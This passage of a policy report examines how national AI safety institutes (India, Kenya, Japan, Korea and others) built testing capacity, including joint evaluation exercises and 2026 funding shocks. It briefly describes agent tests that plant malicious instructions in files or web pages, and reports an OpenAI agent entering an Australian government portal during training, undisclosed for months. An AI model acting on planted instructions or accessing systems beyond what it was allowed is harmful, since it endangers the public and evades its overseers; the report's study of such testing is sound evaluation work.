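India's and Kenya's institutes have so far shown little sign of gaining means of their own. India's government pays universities and companies to develop safety tools, but it is unclear whether its institute employs any evaluators who could use them. Kenya's institute reportedly has a permanent team, yet in July 2026 the government was still planning to create the institute. Both rely heavily on partners, so they help show whether partnerships can give an institute technical capacity.

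### India: a hub for other organisations' projects

In 2024 the Indian government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies on what an AI safety institute should do and how it should operate, according to a ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. On 30 January 2025 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model. The hub sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme, and universities, research bodies and companies join it to take up projects. The announcement gave no staff number or budget for the institute itself.

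Parliamentary records confirm the figure for the wider safety programme. In MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the electronics and IT ministry listed ₹20.46 crore over five years for "Safe & Trusted AI", one of the mission's seven pillars. A crore is ten million, so this is ₹204.6 million. As a share of the whole mission, it is

₹20.46 crore ÷ ₹10,371.92 crore ≈ 0.2%.

The ministry set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies as for safety. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the same safety figure, though the committee may have relied on an older answer from the ministry.

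Spread over five years, the money comes to about ₹4.1 crore a year, or roughly $480,000 at the December 2024 exchange rate. In its 2027 budget request, NIST asked for almost that much for each new post. The money would go further in India, where salaries are lower, but it also has to pay for the partners' research.

The mission has also been slow to spend. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, the entire mission spent ₹19.24 crore in fiscal 2024–25. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and allotted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends both budgets in full, it will have used only about 18% of its total funding after three of its five years. These figures do not show how much went to safety, but Takshashila observed that the mission's pillars other than computing power seemed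 to get little attention.

The ministry had chosen the first eight safety projects by 20 December 2024, six weeks before it announced the institute, so the institute cannot take credit for them. Most are research on subjects such as privacy, bias in health care and making a model forget particular data. Three are closer to testing: an algorithm-auditing toolkit from Civic Data Labs, tools for assessing a model's fairness, and Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the risks and transparency of large language models.

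The mission later chose five more projects, according to Lokmat Times. Three aim to detect deepfakes or forgeries, and a fourth evaluates gender bias in language models for agriculture. The fifth, which is closest to the British red team's work, will develop penetration-testing tools that probe a language model for weaknesses an attacker could use. If all 13 projects shared the safety allocation equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, and nothing would be left to pay staff at the hub.

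### Does India's institute exist yet?

Indian government statements conflict on whether the country's AI safety institute has been established. Before the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the government said India "has established" the institute, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*. But in January the government's principal scientific adviser proposed an AI safety institute to evaluate and test systems, as *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reported. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government note from the eve of the summit, also lists the institute among new bodies the guidelines recommend establishing. A month later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already at work.

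These statements may be consistent if the present institute is mainly a label for the safety projects and the guidelines describe a fuller future organisation. In August 2026, the blogger at veda.ng concluded that India had no staffed directorate with a published series of evaluations.

It is unclear whether the Delhi summit brought the institute any staff, computing power or agreements with developers. On safety, a summit note from the Press Information Bureau pointed to the existing projects and to new rules on synthetic media.

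India has plenty of computing power. When Vaishnaw announced the institute, he also said that cloud companies would make more than 18,000 graphics processors available. The shared pool has since grown to more than 38,000, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. The government offers the processors to start-ups and academics at affordable prices, so the institute's university partners could probably test large open-weight models. But the institute may not have anyone with the authority and staff to order such a test.

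### Can separate projects become a standing ability to test?

A research grant can fund a useful testing tool, but it rarely pays anyone to keep using the tool. Once the grant has ended and the students have graduated, a university team has little reason to update the tool for the next model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. All 12 projects that met its criteria relied on temporary resources, such as research grants, free computing credits or a place in a partner's exercise. The team behind one benchmark, IrokoBench, combined support from five short-term sources. The paper concluded that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to maintaining a permanent ability to test AI.

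They did not study India, and its government may renew successful projects. But the government funds safety tools in much the same way, so the same problem seems likely unless the hub takes over finished tools and employs engineers to maintain them. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that sets technical standards, could also help because it is a partner in three of the first eight projects and will still exist when the grants end.

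The best evidence that the projects had built technical capacity would be a report of the institute testing a named model with several of these tools, followed by a second report on that model's successor. India is not a member of the international network, so no partner institutes are waiting for such results.

### Kenya: a team before an institute

Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya when the network first met in November 2024. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) reproduced the launch statement, which described the members as institutes "and government mandated offices". This wording allowed countries like Kenya to be members without an institute.

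Two years later, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Kenyan institute had a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. The team and mandate would put it ahead of the short-term projects they studied, but they gave no source for either, and most other accounts describe the institute as a plan.

In its national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, Kenya promised only to "potentially" develop a safety institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI Strategy* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. That August, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote that paper.

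In July 2026 Kenya's government published a draft national AI policy. The policy would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute to assess high-risk systems before their wide deployment, Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy* describes the planned institute as an independent technical centre for testing models, red teaming, benchmarking and tracking incidents.

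These accounts are compatible if Kenya already has a small team working under the institute's name and the government now wants to make it a separate organisation. Adan and colleagues estimate that each of the network's two 2025 test reports has four Kenyan co-authors. This suggests a minimum size for the team, but doesn't show who employs its members or how much of their time they spend on testing. They could be permanent civil servants even if the government has no permanent posts for evaluators.

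The institute seems to have had no legal basis of its own in the summer of 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the draft policy is supposed to lead to an AI governance act, and the public had two weeks, until 4 August, to comment on the draft. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots* describes a rival plan for overseeing AI from Senator Karen Nyamu. Her bill would create an AI commissioner with an independent office, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026). Kenya could have both bodies, but they would probably compete for money and for the same few specialists.

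CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a cabinet committee formed on 30 June could resolve disputes between ministries over mandates and resources. The budget of Kenya's institute is also uncertain. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* gives a headline cost for the whole national strategy, which does not show how much the institute would receive.

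The lack of dedicated computing power may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. For one of the joint tests, the Kenyan team wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, which an evaluator could run on a commercial model with little hardware. In one of the African projects, SAfriSenti, South African researchers studied how to judge the sentiment of tweets using university computers and paid cloud services. They had no dedicated funding, but Adan and colleagues still rated their independence as high.

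By contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study but did none of the analysis, which researchers in Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, not a lack of hardware. Both projects were simpler than testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities, but they suggest that Kenya should hire evaluators before it buys many chips.

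### A first step or a substitute?

An optimist would say that the Kenyan institute is at an early stage and that partners can help it develop. Within a few months in 2025, its team went from annotating other people's test results to writing new tasks. South Korea's institute also began with a few borrowed staff, and less than two years later it had evaluated 42 models.

Partners can also supply tests that a small institute could not afford to write. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, supported a contest in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks on language models, as described in its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The organisers checked these and kept 4,216 tests. They have published no results for any particular model, as tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out. Kenya's institute could run the tests on popular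 chatbots and publish results that nobody else has.

A sceptic would argue that membership of the network weakens Kenya's reason to build anything. The government already gets invitations and credit for its contributions, and it had been a member for 20 months when it published its plan to create the institute. This would be a version of the capability trap, in which an organisation wins outside approval before it can do the work.

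Adan and colleagues make a related criticism of the partners, arguing that help can keep a country dependent if the partner decides what to test and runs the models itself, and that more help on the same terms would not change this. In the African projects, teams that designed an evaluation but relied on others for computing power or model access achieved at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents whether Kenya chose its limited role or had no alternative.

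The sceptic's argument fits India less well because India is not a member of the network. But India's list of projects could have a similar effect at home by giving officials something to cite when people ask about safety.

The two views lead to different expectations, which later budgets and test reports could check.

| Situation | If partners are helping to build capacity | If the partnership is a substitute |
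|---|---|---|
| A joint test ends | Kenya's team reruns its own tasks on a newer model | Nobody uses the tasks again until the next exercise |
| A grant ends | The government pays to keep the tool and the people who run it | The tool goes out of date and the researchers move on |
| A partner offers direct access to models | The institute chooses a question, runs the test and publishes the result | Its staff continue to translate and annotate |
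| The government sets its yearly budget | It pays for permanent evaluators | It pays only for projects and events |

The offer of direct access would be the most informative, because it would show whether an institute lacks interest or only opportunity. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access and lead at least one part of the work. If Kenya's institute had that chance and still ran no models, the sceptic's case would be much stronger.

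In 2025 Adan and Wiaterek, with Segun and colleagues, had already proposed a different answer, an African AI safety institute, along with an early warning system that would include tests in more than 25 African languages. They reported that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. In 2026 Adan and colleagues called for multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and authority to decide what to evaluate, so that Africa would have lasting institutions as well as projects.

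Sharing an institute makes sense when specialists are scarce. If ten governments could each afford three evaluators, ten separate teams would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological risks and several languages, while a joint team of 30 might manage it. But the governments would have to agree on a location, a budget and rules for handling confidential models. Japan's institute has found such coordination difficult with 12 ministries and agencies from a single country. Some governments might also treat membership as a reason not to hire anyone at home. If the founders committed money for a set number of evaluators before announcing the institute, they could reduce the risk of creating another one that exists in name only.

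## Do joint tests show more institutes running models themselves?

Members of the international network published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They offer the best chance to compare the same institutes on the same kind of work over time. In the second exercise, 4 of 10 members ran models themselves, and in the third, 6 of 9 did. The increase looks like growing technical capacity, though part of it probably came from how the members divided the work.

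### What the exercises tested

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot that Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. They tested one open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members contributed "input", but the report does not name them.

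The second exercise mainly tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 699 prompts about subjects such as violent crime and privacy. They produced more than 6,000 translations of these prompts to cover nine languages besides English. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing tool.

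A third AI model judged the answers, and people from the institutes then labelled the same answers. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Japan and Australia each repeated the test in one language, with the same settings but a slightly different computing set-up, to see whether the set-up affected the results. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

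The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the first, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction.

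One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures understate how safely the agents behaved, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not get its tools to work. Translation caused some of the tool failures, because a tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

Britain led the second part, on cybersecurity. Evaluators ran two open models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks, then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the success rate. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Most setting changes had little effect, though one model did worse at higher "temperature", which makes its output more random.

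### Who did what

Adan and colleagues used the reports to make one record for each member in each exercise. There are 29 records instead of 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Each record shows whether the institute led the design, added something new such as tasks or metrics, or only translated, annotated and analysed. It also shows whether the institute ran the main tests, ran tests of its own or has no documented model runs. Three researchers agreed on these classifications through discussion and rated how clearly the reports supported each record.

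The table summarises their results.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Britain | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on cyber analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role unknown | Co-led and ran models | Translation, annotation and analysis |
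| Australia | Role unknown | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Role unknown | Supplied a cyber benchmark; annotation and analysis | Ran models |
| South Korea | Role unknown | Translation, annotation and analysis | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Role unknown | Commented on cyber analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Role unknown | Translation, annotation and analysis | Translation, annotation and analysis |
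| Kenya | Role unknown | Annotation and analysis | Wrote ten tasks; translation, annotation and analysis |

Among the nine members that took part in both exercises after the pilot, the number running models rose from four to six. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office started running them, while Japan stopped. The pilot can't be used to measure change because its report names only the three members that led it.

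### The institutes that started running models

France and South Korea provide the best evidence of skill among the three newcomers, because they designed their own variations on the main test. The French evaluators noticed that the judge model had to identify the type of task, even though the testers already knew it. They wrote a simpler prompt for the judge, added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked, and tried it on a different model they hosted themselves.

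The Korean evaluators tested one agent at 11 temperature settings, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in safety. They also compared six other models of various sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception they could not fully explain. Planning these experiments required more technical skill than just running a model.

However, both reports list the same seven South Korean contributors. They may have learned to run such tests between February and July, but it is at least as likely that they already knew how and had spent the earlier exercise annotating Korean answers because the network needed Korean speakers. France's three contributors to the February report also contributed to the second, and three others joined them.

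The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests alongside Britain and Australia, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also reports. The tests are the clearest public sign that the Office has people who can run an evaluation, and they took place about a year before it could fine companies. The four people from the Office who contributed worked mostly with other institutes' tools, including Britain's Inspect and the American centre's version of one benchmark.

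Running a test on supplied tools is easier than designing one, but it still takes technical work. With ten attempts per task and two models, a full set of baseline runs came to

119 × 10 × 2 = 2,380 attempts,

before anyone changed a setting. Evaluators also had to look into failures, to separate an agent that could not solve a task from one whose files were missing. Still, Adan and colleagues have no record of the Office designing any part of the exercise, so it has yet to show that it could build a test for a risk that nobody else had covered.

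### Australia and Japan relied on outside researchers

Australia ran models in February 2025, nine months before its government announced an institute and sixteen months before the institute opened. The ability came from five other organisations. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from the national science agency's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales. The department's page on the third exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists the same five.

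Australia therefore counts as a member that ran models, but not as an institute that gained capacity. Its case also casts doubt on the other entries, because a country's name in a joint report may refer to a government team, a university or a contractor.

Japan's change of role seems to have a similar explanation. Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues, who worked on the tests, described them at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025 in *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* ("On the joint testing exercises in the AISI international network"). Only two of the seven authors gave the Japanese institute as an affiliation, and both also listed another employer. The other five came from the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics and a company called SherLOCK.

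Five people contributed for Japan in the February exercise. Three of them, from the University of Tokyo and the National Institute of Informatics, do not appear in the July report, which lists three contributors for Japan and documents no Japanese model runs. The institute may have been able to run tests only with those researchers' help, which would fit the Cabinet Office's finding in April 2026 that the institute could not evaluate models by itself. But Japan might also have chosen a smaller role in the third exercise, or the researchers might have left because Japan had no test runs for them to do.

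Sources differ even on Japan's formal role. The Australian department lists Japan among the leaders of the third exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain as leading its two parts.

### Canada and Kenya

Canada had nine contributors in the third exercise, up from about four in the second, but neither report documents it running a model. A lack of money is probably not the reason, because Canada is rich and has strong AI laboratories. Canada may have preferred to contribute its researchers' knowledge of languages such as Farsi, but, as with Kenya, the reports do not show whether it had a choice.

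The same four people represented Kenya both times. Their ten tasks for the third exercise were new, while France's 13 for the same part came from an existing public benchmark. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and provided the scoring rules, so the exercise is evidence that Kenya can design part of a test, but not that it can run one.

Annotation can matter as much as running the models. In the third exercise, the judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the model and language. The judges tended to be too lenient, and in one case they classified a task as harmless even though it required an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without annotators who knew those languages, the network would have published less reliable results.

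### Does the increase show growing capacity?

The American record is the best reason for caution. It shows no model runs in February 2025, although the US institute had helped lead the pilot three months earlier and had tested OpenAI's o1 with Britain in December. The institute plainly could still run models in February but had a smaller role in that exercise. Canada's or Japan's institute could likewise be able to run models but look inactive in a joint test.

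The design of the third exercise also gave more institutes a chance to run models. In the second, Singapore ran the main language tests, and the Japanese and Australian runs served mostly as checks. In the third, the institutes working on cybersecurity divided the test settings among themselves, so the EU AI Office and Australia had something to run. This change alone could explain an increase from four to six.

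Five months is also a short time to build a testing team. A government would have to advertise the posts, hire evaluators and get them access to computers before they could start work, and the network then had to analyse and write up the results. So the newcomers probably had most of the necessary skill by February.

Missing information could also have affected the count. Adan and colleagues write "none recorded" when a report does not mention a role, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than their partners'. Their evidence on the EU AI Office and the United States in the second exercise is especially thin. If both had run models without getting credit, the earlier count would have been 6 of 10, and the increase would almost disappear.

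The exercises are better evidence of what institutes could do by July 2025 than of how much they had improved. France and South Korea could design and run their own variations, and the EU AI Office could run a shared test. This makes France's institute look somewhat stronger than its 2026 publications suggest. The 42 models South Korea's institute had evaluated by August 2026 are much better evidence of its growth than its change of role in the joint tests.

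### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

A fourth exercise would help show whether these institutes kept their ability, but Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026. Japan AISI's list of international activities, *活動(International)*, has no joint test after the reports of July 2025. Its latest entry, from 29 May 2026, is a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI. Some members still test together outside the network's exercises, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

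Since December 2025, when the network dropped "safety" from its name, its published work has mainly been about how to evaluate models. The American centre hosted that month's meeting in San Diego, where members and companies discussed good practice in automated testing. According to NIST (2026), the early consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, and the centre would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. UK AISI published a summary of the discussions in February.

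The network published its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under its new initials, NAAIMES. The guide advises outside evaluators, including those new to the work, to score every model's answers by the same rules and to check automated scores against human judgements on a sample, precautions that the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

The guide covers fairly basic testing, in which evaluators use existing questions and a computer grades the answers. It leaves out how to build an evaluation, interpret the results, attack a model's safeguards or test agents. An institute can help write or approve such advice without running a model, so the guide is weak evidence of which members have technical capacity. It might still help the weaker members start testing.

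Individual members have gone further in a series of posts. For example, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) discusses testing a complete product, including the tools and safeguards around the model. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents, but AISI mentioned no new joint test when it described those plans in July.

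## Which pressures explain who gained capacity?

The South Korean and Canadian institutes both opened in November 2024, the month the international network first met, with both countries as members. By August 2026 the Korean institute had evaluated 42 models, while the Canadian one had published no results of its own for a named model. Age and membership can't explain that difference, but technical staff, help from abroad, a crisis, a political sponsor with money or a legal duty might. The best way to check each one is to see whether it came before the gain in capacity.

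### Technical staff

If technical staff drive an institute's growth, they should arrive first and begin testing before anyone in government demands it. South Korea's record fits this pattern well. Its institute started with a few borrowed specialists and was designing its own experiments by July 2025. That was three months before its director spoke of a sharp increase in funding and six months before the country's AI law took effect.

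Total staff numbers explain much less. Japan's Cabinet Office lists about 30 employees for the American institute in 2024, with a target of 80, and 31 for the Japanese institute in 2026. The American institute had helped test an unreleased OpenAI model by the time it was 13 months old, while the Japanese one still could not run its own tests after two years. Skill was not the Americans' only advantage, since they also had an experienced British partner and agreements with two developers.

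Japan's documented model runs in the joint tests ended when three outside researchers left the team. Having experts in the country was not enough for Canada, because most of them work outside its institute. Experts seem to help an institute most when it can decide how they spend their time.

The explanation is also partly circular, because an institute that employs evaluators has more technical capacity by definition. The order of events in South Korea is more informative.

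### Partners and peers

Network membership is a poor test of foreign influence because ten of the twelve bodies compared here are members. Canada and Kenya have belonged for two years, but neither is documented as having run a model in the joint exercises, so joining is not enough to build capacity. India and Germany are outside the network and have no known tests of their own. This fits the theory that foreign influence builds capacity, but Germany's institute is only a few months old.

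Direct help is a more promising explanation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The EU AI Office ran its part of a joint test largely on other institutes' tools, including Britain's Inspect. But a government still needs engineers who can use these tools.

Foreign examples have had their clearest effect on targets. When Prime Minister Takaichi ordered Japan's expansion in December 2025, she asked for 200 staff because Britain had 200. In Australia, the opinion article in Pearls and Irritations complained that the British institute received 16 times as much money and had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while Australia's had no such opportunity. The ratio is about right. Dudley-Nicholson puts the British budget at $120 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, and Australia promised its institute A$29.9 million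 over four years:

A$120 million ÷ (A$29.9 million ÷ 4) ≈ 16.

The comparison did not persuade the Australian government. A few weeks later Tim Ayres, the responsible minister, defended the existing budget in the Senate. Japan did respond with money, but seven months after the order its institute had still not published a test of a named model. Peers can influence how much a government promises more than what it delivers.

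### Did the shocks of 2026 bring money?

If crises explain who gained capacity, money and staff should follow a shock within months, and official documents should cite it as the reason. Several events in 2026 can help test this. In April Anthropic revealed Mythos. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that its models did this during internal training and evaluation. The company did not inform the government until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

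The timeline sets these events beside decisions about the institutes and about other agencies. A dash means no known shock or decision.

| Date | Shock | Decisions about the institutes | Decisions about other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | — | Britain allots its institute £240 million | — |
| October 2025 | — | South Korea's director expects a sharp budget increase for 2026 | — |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a hacking campaign carried out mostly by AI | Australia announces its institute, with A$29.9 million | — |
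| December 2025 | — | Japan orders an expansion towards 200 staff, with ¥8.8 billion to start it | — |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals Mythos | Japan's Cabinet Office plans for 100 staff by March 2029 | — |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent enters the Australian portal, unknown to the government | Australia's institute opens on its original budget; Canada promises C$50 million for expansion | The United States gives the NSA and other agencies a leading role in cyber tests |
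| July 2026 | — | Japan calls for more technical staff but gives no number | — |
| September 2026 | The Australian breach becomes public; Britain's institute loses early access to some models | — | — |
| October 2026 | Large data breaches in Japan | Britain adds £120 million | Britain puts £130 million into cyber defence; Japan announces a team of ethical hackers |
| November 2026 | — | Australia wants its institute to test new models independently | Australia announces an AI safety regulator; Japan announces a $63 million cybersecurity package |

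Six of these decisions gave or promised an institute money. Four of the six came before Mythos, so the crises of 2026 cannot have started most of the growth. Canada's promise and Britain's £120 million came after Mythos, though Canada's may not be new money.

An earlier shock might have influenced Japan. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese government had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for a hacking campaign. Japan's Cabinet Office summarised the report in an annex to its plan for the institute, and said humans do only 10–20% of the work in such attacks. But the annex dates from April 2026, four months after the order to expand the institute. The order mentions growing anxiety about AI safety but no particular incident. The ruling party's proposals from the same day as the order refer to AI cyberattacks, so politicians were at least thinking about the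 subject.

Britain's £120 million fits the crisis account better, since it came a month after the Australian breach became public and less than two weeks after the institute regained access to American models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the security spending by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" in general. Only Hürriyet Daily News connects it with the incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing. The Budget was due that week anyway, and alarming events were so frequent in 2026 that almost any decision that autumn would have followed one within weeks.

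Ministers did talk about the shocks. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), delivered the month Anthropic revealed Mythos, named the model, said the institute had tested it, and used the example to argue that government and industry had to work together. In June, according to Japan Herald, Japan redrafted its AI plan with Mythos in mind, but the new plan dropped the staffing target.

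The clearest official link between a shock and a decision comes from Australia. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), states in its first sentence that the OpenAI incident triggered it. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a regulator that can impose large fines. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the AI Safety Institute would do Australia's independent testing of new models. However, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) mentions no new staff or money for the institute. The crisis seems to have brought the institute more work, and perhaps more influence, but not yet more evaluators.

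Governments also responded to shocks by funding other agencies. Britain's October package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence (the latter reported in Stan (2026), *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The institute received 29% of the £415 million allocated to it and these two areas combined.

Japan's industry ministry created a team to look for weaknesses in computer systems in response to a wave of data leaks, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks*. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a $63 million package, slightly larger than the ¥8.8 billion for the AI institute (about $59 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper).

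Testing a model can show a government that hackers will soon have better tools, but it doesn't repair an old government website. A cyberattack may therefore be a stronger argument for hiring security engineers than for hiring AI evaluators.

The American centre may be a partial exception, because it announced three new agreements with developers a month after Mythos. But such agreements take time to negotiate, so the talks may have begun before Mythos.

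### Sponsors and laws

Britain provides the best evidence that a political sponsor matters. Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million before the institute existed, and the specialists followed. The institute's growth does not seem to have depended on Sunak personally, since the next government gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. The minister for AI now also attends cabinet. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* places the £240 million in a research settlement that runs from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which would make it £60 million a year. Adding the first £100 million gives £340 million, close to the £360 million that The New York Times reported.

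Funding has been less effective elsewhere. Japan's institute had a prime minister's support and ¥8.8 billion, but its test environment was still in preparation by July 2026. Most of Canada's C$50 million went to outside researchers. The American institute completed more than 40 evaluations with an appropriation of about $10 million a year. A large budget seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for technical capacity, at least in the first year, though it probably determines how many kinds of risk an institute can cover.

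A legal duty may prompt an institute to hire testers, but some institutes have tested models without one. Britain and the United States have tested many models without such a duty, and South Korea's evaluators were running tests before their country's AI law took effect. The EU AI Office advertised about 40 enforcement posts as it gained the power to fine companies. It had already run models in a joint test before its rules for general-purpose models applied, though it knew the rules were coming.

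In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, argues for expert institutions using the example of early factory laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, and even then it had only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example suits a safety institute well, because a legal duty gives ministers a reason to hire evaluators, but the government still has to find and pay them.

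Australia could soon provide a better test. Its planned law would require developers to let outside experts evaluate their systems. If legal duties matter, the country's institute should start hiring more evaluators once the law passes, or shortly before.

### Other explanations

Perhaps the institutes were never symbolic and have simply been developing. An internal plan that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law supports this. Under the plan, officials were to give priority to technical experts who could begin assessing advanced models, and to buy the computer systems those experts would need. The plan carried a cabinet security marking, so it was not written to impress the public. According to Charlton, the institute was already testing models by July 2026, two months before the government learned of the OpenAI breach.

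Australia's and Germany's institutes may well have short records because they are new, but age does not explain the differences among the older institutes. South Korea's has done far more testing than Japan's, which was founded nine months earlier, and Canada's, which is the same age. If every institute followed the same path from its founding, so large a lead would be surprising.

General spending on AI is a stronger rival explanation. Britain's £240 million was 12% of a £2 billion allocation for its AI action plan, and Japan's ¥8.8 billion also came from a much larger package of AI measures. Without those larger sums, both institutes might have received less. But growth in the total can't fully explain J-AISI's increase, because its share rose about tenfold. The Japanese government must have given it higher priority. India has spent heavily on computing power for AI but very little on safety.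 South Korea is harder to judge, because the national AI budget and the institute's funding both rose in 2026.

Another possibility is that Britain and the United States created new security bodies under old names. Japan's Cabinet Office says both have moved from safety towards security, and that the British institute works with the country's defence science laboratory. Most of the evidence suggests that the British institute is still the same body, since the staff stayed and the tests continued. The American centre has changed more, but its main method is still evaluation. The turn to security may still help explain the funding, since a finance minister can defend spending on national security more easily than spending on an unfamiliar field of research.

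Some governments may also have wanted a different kind of institute. Japan's Cabinet Office says the British and American governments build their own ability to test models, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and researchers. Canada's lack of published tests looks less like a failure if its government mainly wanted to fund research. The grouping is loose, since South Korea's institute has tested dozens of models itself, but it suggests that a government can be serious about its institute without following Britain's path.

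### How an institute can lose what it has gained

One-off funding is the easiest danger to foresee. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office still had to work out how to give J-AISI stable yearly funding. The American centre's federal loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so if nothing has replaced it, the centre has had about a third less to spend since October.

Short secondments wear down an institute more slowly. If the 13 officials whom Japan planned to borrow stay for 18 months on average, J-AISI will need

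13 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 9 replacements a year

just to keep the same number. The Australian review recommends that the government explore secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. These could teach officials a great deal about how developers test their models, but the institute would need permanent evaluators to keep that knowledge. It would also have to decide whether someone on loan from a developer may work on tests of that developer's models.

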